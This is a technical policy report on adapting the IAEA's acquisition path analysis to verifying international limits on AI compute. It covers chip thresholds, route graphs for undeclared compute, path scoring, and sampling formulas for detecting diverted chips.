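# Combining detection probabilities across the routes to undeclared AI compute

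## What inspectors mean by an acquisition path

Acquisition path analysis is a way of checking whether inspections cover every route by which a country could break an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, applies it to the routes that lead to material for a weapon. Each route, called an acquisition path, is a sequence of activities, such as importing equipment and then enriching uranium in a hidden plant.

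Researchers have proposed agreements to limit the computing power, or compute, used for artificial intelligence (AI). These would face the same difficulty. A country could break such an agreement by misusing a data centre it has opened to inspection, moving chips out of that data centre, buying unreported chips, or running chips in a building that inspectors do not know about.

In this report, the State is the country under inspection, and the Inspectorate is the body that checks its compliance, whether an international agency or the other party to the agreement. The Inspectorate has to estimate how likely inspectors would be to notice in time to act if the State tried to assemble a prohibited amount of compute by any feasible route. This probability measures how well the inspections would detect an attempt, so it can be low even for a State that has no intention of cheating.

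### Why inspectors would count chips

People who propose these agreements worry about what AI systems can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit systems by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will do before it is trained. Compute is easier to limit because frontier developers need thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which few companies make.

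Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that inspectors can account for compute with less intrusion than for other inputs such as electricity, data and algorithms. They argue that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a State could hide them easily.

Compute becomes a worse stand-in for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation when they run, without new training. An Inspectorate could therefore count every chip correctly and still miss what the agreement was meant to prevent, unless the parties keep revising the limit.

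Chips differ in speed, so inspectors need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so two chips of half that speed make one H100e.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement requires monitoring or forbids use. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has thresholds for training and a separate one for hardware:

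| What the threshold limits | Amount | What follows above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations in one training run | $10^{22}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Operations in one training run | $10^{24}$ | Prohibition |
| Chips in one place or one network | 16 H100e (about $500,000 in 2025) | The chips must sit in a monitored facility |

The hardware limit is there to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. On the draft's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it again), each H100 delivers about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. Sixteen of them need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. But the time shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. On the same assumptions a hidden site with 1,000 H100e would reach the prohibited level in

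$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or just under twelve days. Inspectors who visit once a quarter would probably arrive after the run had finished.

Baker and colleagues use a much higher threshold, defining large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The choice of threshold changes every later probability, because a room with 20 chips and a campus with 20,000 are not equally likely to be discovered. A detection probability therefore means little without a stated assumption about how much compute the State is hiding.

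### Detection, non-detection and false alarm

Suppose that at the end of an inspection period the Inspectorate either raises an alarm or does not, and that the State has either complied or not. That gives four outcomes. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, set them out for nuclear inspections in a table that carries over to AI compute without change:

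| | No alarm | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State complies** | Correct silence: $1-\alpha$ | False alarm: $\alpha$ |
| **State violates** | Missed violation: $\beta$ | Detection: $1-\beta$ |

The false-alarm probability, $\alpha$, is the chance of an alarm when the State is complying. The non-detection probability, $\beta$, is the chance of no alarm when it is in violation, so the detection probability is $1-\beta$.

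The table does not give the probability that the State is in violation, so a 90% detection probability does not mean that an alarm has a 90% chance of being correct.

Judging an inspection system also requires considering both errors. An Inspectorate that accused every State every year would never miss a violation, so its $\beta$ would be zero, but its alarms would not help distinguish violators from compliant States.

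### Steps, paths and path coverage

A path to prohibited compute is a sequence of steps that leaves the State able to run more compute than the agreement allows. Each step is one activity, such as making an unreported purchase or operating an undeclared site.

Path coverage is the probability that inspectors detect at least one step on the path in time to act. Detecting one step is enough because it gives them grounds to look for the rest. The time condition is easy to overlook when calculating this probability. Daley points out that if inspectors find a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn about the run too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

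Here is an example with invented numbers. A State wants 1,000 H100e for a prohibited training run and has two ways to get them.

- It can use chips in a declared data centre, meaning one that it has reported and opened to inspection, and disguise the work. Inspectors would detect this in time with probability 0.90.
- It can buy chips through a front company, which inspectors would detect with probability 0.10, and run them in an undeclared building, which they would detect with probability 0.20.

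If the two detections on the purchase path are independent, inspectors miss both with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the coverage of that path is 0.28.

If the Inspectorate puts more staff and better instruments into the declared data centre, detection there rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Coverage of the purchase path stays at 0.28, because neither of its steps involves the declared data centre. A State that wants to avoid being caught and roughly knows these numbers will buy the chips. Reporting the average over the two paths would therefore be misleading, because it rises from 0.59 to about 0.64 while coverage of the path the State would choose stays the same.

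The most important figure is the one for the weakest path, which is the feasible path with the lowest coverage. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that in AI verification generally, a violator needs to get past only one part of the system and will pick the part where discovery is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. But they note that the State may accept a riskier path if the safest one costs too much, and that it may spread the violation over several paths in amounts too small to notice on any of them.

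Inspections of declared facilities can detect some hidden activity. If the State stocks its secret site with chips from a declared data centre, an inventory count at the data centre may show that they are missing. But these inspections provide no information about paths that never involve a declared facility.

### How the IAEA came to judge the State as a whole

Nuclear inspectors learned this from Iraq. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* traces the change through the wording of IAEA documents. After its founding in 1957, the agency worked mainly under agreements that covered only listed material, equipment and facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required States without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards (the IAEA's term for its verification measures) on all nuclear material in peaceful use. In practice, inspectors still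 concentrated on what States had declared.

The agency's conclusions had the same scope. In its first annual report on safeguards, covering 1976, the agency found no diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded material in any of the 40 States where it had carried out inspections. Its statement for 1990 was much the same.

After the Gulf War, inspectors working under a Security Council resolution found that Iraq had been hiding several methods of enriching uranium, including gas centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, as well as laboratory-scale plutonium separation. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if the programme had gone on undetected. The clean statement for 1990 may well have been accurate about the safeguarded material it covered, but a large part of the danger lay elsewhere. In its statement for 1991, the IAEA acknowledged that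 violations could go undetected, particularly at undeclared facilities.

In 1992 the agency also found anomalies in North Korea's declarations. From then on inspectors had to establish both the correctness of a declaration (what the State reported is accurate) and its completeness (the State left nothing out). Mayhew stresses that the IAEA had always had the authority to check completeness but had seldom used it. A reform effort, Programme 93+2, produced the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the States that adopt it.

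The approach that grew out of these reforms has been called the State-level concept since 2004. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), it means considering a State's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the scope of its safeguards agreement. By August 2014 the agency was applying tailored approaches to 53 States. It claimed that safeguards can give credible but not absolute assurance. From 2012 some member States objected to the concept and to how the agency had explained it, and the dispute came to include whether the IAEA was objective.

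Listner and colleagues break the concept into three processes. Inspectors first identify the plausible acquisition paths. They then set and rank technical objectives, which are the things they must be able to detect at particular steps. Last, they choose measures that would meet those objectives. For AI compute, inspectors might first identify a path through second-hand dealers. A technical objective for that path might be to detect unreported purchases adding up to 1,000 H100e within three months, and a suitable measure might be an audit of dealers' sales records.

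When Listner and colleagues wrote, analysts could already calculate detection probabilities for declared nuclear facilities, but most thought it impossible for undeclared ones, because a hidden plant can be anywhere in the State, evidence of a secret import can turn up anywhere in the world, and it is not clear which clues to look for. Listner and colleagues replied that an agency with figures for only half of its work cannot explain why it divides its budget as it does. Inspectors of AI compute would face the same problem, since their best figures would be for the places where the State has let them in.

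### Agreements that would need such an analysis

Any agreement that lets States keep AI chips but forbids large undeclared holdings raises the problem of how to give each side justified confidence that the other has no secret project running on undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list this as a significant challenge for the agreement they have drafted, which the United States and China would lead. Within 120 days, each State would gather all its clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. Each State would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A technical body would coordinate monitoring, and parties could carry out challenge inspections of suspect sites. Path analysis is a method for working out how much confidence these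 measures would support.

Baker and colleagues modify a framework used by the IAEA so that it can check many possible rules, rather than proposing a treaty text. Inspectors would verify that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, that declared data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. The last two goals are similar to what the IAEA must detect in States with comprehensive safeguards agreements: undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State.

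Daley considers a lighter agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and keep developing AI. Even then, someone must decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Daley regards the answer as partly political and cites a good precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and neither number was based on seismology. Path analysis can estimate how much coverage a given set of inspections would provide, but it can't settle how much is enough.

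As of early December 2026, no agreement that provides for inspections of compute appears to be in force, so nobody has inspection records to check a detection probability for AI chips against. In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and on a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has a verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The notification system was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained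 how anyone would monitor compliance.

The White House also has an accord with American AI companies, which promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Those auditors would check the safety of the companies' models rather than search a country for chips. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in late November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

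## Listing the routes to prohibited compute

An Inspectorate can't find the weakest path if that path is missing from its list. Path analysis therefore starts with mapping every way the State could get what the agreement forbids, before anyone estimates a probability.

Listner and colleagues draw this map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). In the nuclear version, each node is a form of material and each edge is a process that leads from one form to another. A path is any chain of edges from a starting node, called Origin, to material usable in a weapon. Several edges can join the same two nodes, because a State can often get from one form to the next in more than one way.

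Analysts begin with the Physical Model, an IAEA reference collection that describes the relevant technologies and materials and the signs that would reveal them. They then fit it to the State in question. Listner and colleagues sort the processes into four kinds, each of which has a rough counterpart for AI compute:

| Kind of process | Nuclear material | AI compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | Removing declared material from a declared facility | Moving registered chips out of a declared data centre |
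| Misuse | Making or processing undeclared material in a declared facility | Running prohibited work in a declared data centre, or making unreported chips in a declared chip plant |
| Undeclared import | Bringing in material without reporting it | Buying chips abroad and bringing them in without reporting them |
| Clandestine processing | Processing material in a secret facility | Making or running chips at an undeclared site |

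If a State has no enrichment plants, analysts delete the edges for misusing them from its graph. They keep the clandestine edges for every State, because any State might build a secret plant. Inspectors of AI compute could likewise drop the misuse of chip plants for a State that has none, but they would have to keep the route through an undeclared site for every State.

The IAEA's own list has a fifth kind of step, which is domestic production of uranium or thorium that is not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment (Renda, Kim and colleagues, *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*). The closest counterpart for AI would be domestic production of chip-making inputs, such as memory, before there is a finished chip to register.

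The activities that belong on the graph also depend on what the agreement forbids. Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, adapt the method to States that already have nuclear weapons, where much of the activity on the graph may be legal. They keep permitted activities in the model but set their detection probability to zero, since nobody needs to monitor them. Under an agreement on compute, the threshold would determine which hidden sites count as violations.

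### Where chips differ from nuclear material

The nuclear graph needs some changes before it fits AI compute, because chips behave differently from uranium in several ways.

Inspectors can count chips one by one and check their serial numbers, whereas they have to measure bulk nuclear material, and every measurement has some error. In that respect chips are more like warheads. Allen and colleagues report on a 2014 exercise in which specialists applied path analysis to an imaginary treaty that capped each side at 500 deployed warheads. One extra warhead would hardly alter the military balance, but finding it might indicate cheating on a larger scale. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest setting two quantities, one that inspectors should be able to detect and a larger one that would threaten security. Similarly, a handful of chips missing from a data centre can't train a frontier model, but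 inspectors would still want to know where they went.

Computation also leaves the chips intact. A State could run prohibited work on declared chips for four months and then return them to permitted work, and inventories taken before and after would show every chip in place. The State could do this repeatedly. So the nodes of an AI graph should describe the status of the chips (registered, unregistered, running prohibited work) instead of their physical form.

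Allen and colleagues made that change for warheads. In one path from the exercise, a State loads declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, and its deployed total rises from 500 to 660. The treaty permits both the warheads and the aircraft in reserve, so the only violation is the change in their status.

The third difference is that a State might link chips at several sites over a network, whereas nuclear material from several sources has to be brought together before it can go into one weapon. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect training methods that need little communication between chips to make linking sites easier.

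Baker and colleagues warned that a State might spread a violation over several routes. Pooling makes this easier, which is awkward for a method that examines one path at a time. A State that wants 100,000 H100e could get 25,000 by each of four routes. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem. The Lawrence Livermore report *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis* notes that a State may combine diversion, misuse, clandestine production and illicit import. Four routes give 15 possible combinations, counting each route on its own, even before considering how the chips are divided among them. An Inspectorate would at least need to repeat its analysis for smaller amounts per route.

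### Declared facilities, supply channels and undeclared sites

No complete graph of this kind for AI compute appears to have been published, nor does a counterpart to the IAEA's Physical Model. The closest thing is the taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, who divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three sub-problems. Each of them corresponds to a place where inspectors would look:

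| Sub-problem | Success criterion | Where inspectors look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escape from the control regime | No monitored facility violates the agreement | Declared facilities |
| Uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities | Supply channels |
| Hidden capacity | Inspectors find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities | Undeclared sites |

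Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and sorted the measures under these headings. Of the 34 kinds of measure in their tables, 15 are meant to prevent escape, 11 to prevent uncontrolled acquisition, and 8 to detect hidden capacity. They conclude that the literature concentrates on escape, but they expect the detection of hidden capacity to fail first as violations require less compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

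Path analysis follows what a State does from start to finish, so one path can cross several of the sub-problems into which the taxonomy sorts measures. For example, a State that secretly buys chips and runs them in a secret building has to get past the controls on acquisition and then avoid the search for hidden capacity.

Diversion doesn't fit neatly under any one heading. The diagram by Koopmanschap and Barten has an arrow from a monitored facility to a violation, but none for moving chips from a monitored facility to a hidden location. The omission matters for their conclusion that inspectors who control the supply of new chips need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. That's true only if registered chips also stay where they are, because a State that can remove them can create new hidden capacity at any time, even if inspectors control supply perfectly.

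The taxonomy also omits some things that path analysis needs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and don't assign probabilities or scores to the ways of breaking an agreement. They cover only specialised AI chips, which excludes a State doing the same work on consumer graphics cards.

### A State that wants 100,000 H100e

A worked example illustrates the rest of the method. The State and all of its scores are invented. The State wants to have 100,000 H100e running prohibited work within 24 months. It already has declared data centres with much more capacity than that, as well as a declared plant that can make AI chips.

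The quantity is large because some proposed limits are high. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100e would pass their draft's prohibition level of $10^{24}$ operations in under three hours. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the prohibition at $10^{27}$. Reaching that would take

$$t = \frac{10^{27}}{100{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

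or about 117 days.

The State has four routes:

1. **Misuse.** It runs the prohibited work in its declared data centres and disguises it.
2. **Diversion.** It moves registered chips out of its declared data centres and runs them at an undeclared site.
3. **Purchase.** It buys chips without reporting them, imports them, and runs them at an undeclared site.
4. **Manufacture.** It makes chips without reporting them and runs them at an undeclared site.

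Unreported manufacture could mean hiding part of the declared chip plant's output or building a secret plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant could not produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They point out that only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Hiding output from the declared plant is therefore easier, and the scores below are for that version. The secret plant still stays on the graph, under the rule that analysts never delete a clandestine edge.

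The graph for this State has four nodes: Origin, registered chips, unregistered chips, and prohibited compute. The edge from Origin to registered chips represents the State's existing declared stock and has zero weight. Misuse leads from registered chips to prohibited compute. Diversion leads from registered to unregistered chips. Purchase and manufacture both lead from Origin to unregistered chips. Running an undeclared site leads from unregistered chips to prohibited compute.

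Listner and colleagues use a depth-first search to extract the paths. The program follows one edge after another until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up to the last node with an untried edge and follows that edge. Here it might start with the registered chips and take the misuse edge to prohibited compute, which gives the misuse route. It would then back up to the registered chips and follow diversion and the undeclared site, which gives the diversion route. After that it would back up to Origin, find the purchase route and then the manufacture route, and stop when no untried edges were left.

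Analysts can list four paths without a computer, but the number of paths grows quickly with detail. If they distinguished six ways of getting chips, three ways of moving them and four kinds of site, and any combination were possible, those 13 processes would make 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 paths.

Listner and colleagues keep every technically plausible path, not only the easiest, because a State that expects inspectors to watch the easiest path may prefer a harder one.

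### Scoring how attractive each route is

The next task is to rank the paths by how attractive they would be to the State. Experts give each edge three grades, one each for technical difficulty, time and cost. A grade of 0 means very attractive and 3 means very unattractive. The weight of edge $e$ is the average of its three grades, and the length of path $i$ is the sum of the weights of its edges:

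$$w_e = \frac{\text{difficulty}_e + \text{time}_e + \text{cost}_e}{3}, \qquad l_i = \sum_{e \in i} w_e.$$

Shorter paths are more attractive to the State. The experts grade each edge as if there were no inspectors. The risk of detection is included later, when the analysis compares what the State and the Inspectorate could each do.

Here are invented grades for the example:

| Step | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
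| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misusing declared data centres | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Diverting registered chips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Unreported purchase and import | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Unreported manufacture | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Running an undeclared site | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

Misuse is nearly free because the State already has the chips, the building and the power. It mainly gives up the permitted work that the chips would otherwise do. Purchase gets a 2 for cost because 100,000 H100 chips would cost around $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The undeclared site would need about 100 megawatts if power scales in proportion from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100e.

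Adding the weights gives these lengths:

| Route | Sum | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diversion | 0.67 + 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Purchase | 1.33 + 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Manufacture | 2.33 + 1.67 | 4.00 |

(The sums use unrounded weights.) Without inspectors, the State would simply use its declared data centres.

A step with grades of 3, 0 and 0 gets the same weight as a step with three grades of 1, even if the 3 stands for something the State can barely do. A route's length also depends on how finely analysts divide it into steps. If they split the undeclared site into building it and running it, and gave each part a weight of 1.67, every route through that site would become 1.67 longer even though nothing about the State had changed. Analysts therefore have to divide all routes at a similar level of detail before comparing them.

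Time is the hardest grade to interpret. The scoring rule counts a slow step as unattractive, but Allen and colleagues note that a long and very stealthy build-up might suit some States better than a fast one. A State that spread its purchases evenly over 24 months would need to buy about 4,200 H100e a month, which may be easier to hide in ordinary trade than a single order for the full amount. The sum of the time grades is also a poor guide to when the State would finish, because it can build the site while it is buying the chips.

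### How far to trust the estimates of time

Estimates of time also determine which paths analysts consider. The IAEA treats a path as technically plausible if the State could use it to acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. In the example, the corresponding test is 100,000 H100e within 24 months. Analysts exclude paths that fail such a test, so a mistaken estimate can lead them to exclude a path that the State could take.

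Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the proposed methods for estimating these completion times and the historical evidence. They concluded that the estimates can be very uncertain and biased, which could make inspections less effective and less efficient.

Renda and colleagues explain the source of the uncertainty in their earlier paper. For diversion and misuse, the material and facilities already exist, so analysts have firm facts. For a secret plant, almost everything can vary, including how much the State spends and how many tasks it does at once. During the Manhattan Project, engineers worked faster and in parallel to finish a project in less than half the nearly two decades it would have taken in peacetime. Renda and colleagues also cite a study of American intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, in which some underestimates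 were about as large as the five-year test, so a capability that analysts place five years away may already exist.

The same pattern probably holds for AI compute. Inspectors could estimate quite well how long it takes to repurpose or move registered chips, but they would know much less about how fast a determined State could buy chips through intermediaries or equip a secret site. Suppose that analysts think the manufacture route would take 30 months, with a plausible range from 18 to 42. A strict 24-month test would exclude this route, even though the State might well finish within 24 months. It would be safer to drop a route only when even the shortest credible estimate exceeds the limit.

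Listner and colleagues present their procedure as objective, transparent and reproducible, unlike what they call "reasoning-with-words". The claim is strongest for the search and the arithmetic, which give the same result whoever runs them. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tested the procedure on a hypothetical State, using a spreadsheet for the inputs and a Python program to extract and rank the paths.

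But experts still assign the grades. In the example, lowering the difficulty and cost of purchase by one point each would bring that route level with diversion, at 2.33, and two competent experts could easily differ by that much. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) argue that assessments of a State's capabilities may be less objective than others have suggested, and they propose that analysts assess the uncertainty in their information and treat technical difficulty more formally. Kim and colleagues say it remains contentious whether algorithms should replace human judgement in this work. The IAEA has since developed a software tool for the teams that evaluate each State, and *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to make their path analyses more consistent. Consistent analyses can still share mistakes, so an Inspectorate for AI compute should publish a range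 for each grade, or at least check whether a change of one point would alter the ranking.

### What happens when a route is missing

A wrong grade may put the routes in the wrong order. Leaving out a route is worse, because it can make the result for the whole State too optimistic. The search finds every path on the graph but misses any that the analysts left out.

Allen and colleagues mention such a path for warheads, in which the State leaves some of them out of its baseline declaration, the inventory it submits when the treaty begins. The State in the example could do the same with chips. It might already own 100,000 H100e when the agreement starts, keep them off the register and run them at an undeclared site. None of the four routes covers this, because the State has not misused, diverted, secretly bought or secretly made anything since the agreement began.

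Chips of this kind may well exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Leaving chips off the register takes no technical skill, time or money, so that step gets a weight of zero. The route's length is therefore 1.67, the weight of the undeclared site alone. It ranks second, ahead of diversion, purchase and manufacture.

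It would also be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 0.20 chance of finding the undeclared site, and that monitoring declared facilities and supply channels raises their coverage of each of the four listed routes to at least 0.80. They would report 0.80 coverage for the weakest path. But the omitted chips involve no purchase, manufacture or removal for inspectors to notice, so coverage of that route is only 0.20 unless someone checks the original register.

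The error always goes in the same direction. If $C_i$ is the coverage of route $i$, then

$$\min(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4, C_5) \le \min(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4).$$

Adding a fifth route can lower the detection probability for the weakest path or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. An incomplete list therefore makes the inspections look at least as good as they are, and often better.

Inspectors can look for missing routes by checking which route each proposed measure is meant to block. The tables by Koopmanschap and Barten include restrictions on cloud access for countries outside the agreement. This measure would not block any route on the four-route graph, which suggests that the graph is missing another route. A State could rent computing power abroad without any chip crossing its border.

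The example has only four routes because it assumes that inspectors have confirmed the original register, the State can't rent compute abroad, and consumer graphics cards can't do the work. A real Inspectorate would have to test each assumption or add the corresponding route to its graph.

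## Estimating detection at declared facilities

Two of the four routes in the example, diversion and misuse, begin with chips in a declared data centre. An inventory check can reveal diverted chips but not misused ones, so each route needs its own method and detection probability.

### Finding missing chips by random sampling

Inspectors can't look at a million chips, so they would check a random sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an inspection of this kind, in which inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers and the operator gives them access to check for signs of tampering. The same procedure would reveal missing chips.

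Suppose that the register lists $N$ chips, $D$ of them are missing, and inspectors check $n$. The first chip they ask for is present with probability $(N-D)/N$. If it is, the second is present with probability $(N-D-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these $n$ fractions gives the chance that inspectors happen to pick only chips that are present. The detection probability is one minus that product:

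$$1-\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)^{n},$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ chips out of $N$. The approximation is good when inspectors check only a small part of the register.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 checks find at least one gap with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If 1% are missing, the same 60 checks find a gap with a probability of only 45%. To reach 90% in that case, inspectors need

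$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.99} \approx 229.1,$$

so 230 checks.

The size of the register hardly affects this number. But 1% of 20,000 chips is 200 chips, and 1% of a million is 10,000, which could be enough for a large secret site. Inspectors should therefore start from the quantity they want to detect, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, describes how the agency plans for the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a significant quantity.

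Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, give a formula for the sample that inspectors need, $n = N(1-\beta^{1/D})$, which overshoots the exact answer by at most about three items. It also works when the sample is a large part of the register. For a million registered H100 chips, the required samples are roughly these:

| Missing chips | Share of register | Checks for 90% detection |
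| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 134,000 |

In the example, a few dozen checks would probably expose the diversion of 100,000 H100e. But sampling would almost certainly miss a State that diverted only 16 H100e, the amount at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins to require monitoring.

The State can also choose which chips to take. If some of its registered chips are each worth five H100e, it needs only 20,000 of them, or 2% of a million-chip register, and inspectors need 114 checks instead of 22. Inspectors should calculate $D$ assuming the State will take the fastest chips first.

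Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of calculation. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A State could obtain 8 kg, one significant quantity, by emptying four assemblies. To have a 90% chance of detecting this, inspectors would have to check 1,094 assemblies, or 44% of the total.

Two published estimates consider random checks of exported AI chips by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, or by private auditors. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The formula gives a similar result, a 90% chance of detection from 5,000 random checks when about 460 chips in every million are missing.

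IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a single random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. If each of the 420 inspections over those six months checked only one chip, the chance of finding a particular missing chip among a million would be 0.04%. The estimate therefore makes sense only if each inspection covers a whole site and would reveal one missing chip there. The estimated cost is about $2.5 million a year per million chips.

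### When the sampling figures fail

These probabilities hold only if inspectors choose chips at random from the whole register. Suppose the State has ten data centres with 100,000 chips each and takes 50,000 chips, 5% of the total, from one of them. Sixty random checks across all ten sites have a 95% chance of detecting this. If inspectors instead pick one site at random and make all 60 checks there, the chance falls to about 10%, because they will almost certainly notice the gap if they are at the right site but have only a 10% chance of picking it.

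Advance notice causes a similar problem, because the State can fill the gaps with chips from a site that inspectors aren't visiting. This is one reason *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends short notice and random timing.

The identifiers also have to be authentic. According to press reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, smugglers have evaded checks on exported servers by putting duplicated serial numbers on other machines. To allow for such deception, let $q$ be the probability that a check on a missing chip reveals that it is missing:

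$$1-\beta \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qD}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

If convincing stand-ins fill four-fifths of the gaps, $q$ is 0.2. With 5% of the chips missing, inspectors who check 60 chips then have a 45% chance of detection, compared with 95% without stand-ins. If stand-ins fill every gap, $q$ is zero and so is the detection probability, however many chips inspectors check.

A chip could instead prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss this for chips that report their own location and warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

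More reliable checks usually take longer. In the fuel pond, an experienced inspector can check an assembly in three seconds with the quickest instrument, but that instrument detects a problem only if every fuel rod is missing. The most sensitive instrument detects a single missing rod but takes seven minutes. Krieger and colleagues combine three instruments in a plan that needs about 53 hours of measurement for a 90% chance of detection, compared with 17 hours for a 50% chance. An Inspectorate for AI compute could likewise read the labels on many servers, then open a smaller random sample and test the chips inside.

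Chips can also be absent for legitimate reasons, which causes false alarms. If 0.5% of the registered chips are away for repair on any given day (an invented figure), inspectors making 60 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one chip absent in a State that complies fully. Operators would have to report repairs before inspectors announce which chips they want to see.

Finally, the register has to be complete, since inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on it. They can test the whole register by reconciling chip production with sales, which falls under the supply channels. At a declared data centre, they can also check whether the building has room and power for more chips than the State has reported.

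### Checking the building against its plans

The IAEA calls its version of this check design information verification. The State first describes the facility to the agency in a questionnaire. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the description covers the facility's layout, the form, quantity, location and flow of its nuclear material, and the procedures for accounting for that material. For a new facility, the State must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, and must report relevant changes until decommissioning.

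The agency checks whether the description gives it enough information to plan inspections. It also lists the essential equipment, meaning anything that could affect what the facility can do or how much material it can hold. Inspectors then visit the site and compare the building and equipment with the description. They repeat these visits because someone could later alter a building that matched the description when it opened.

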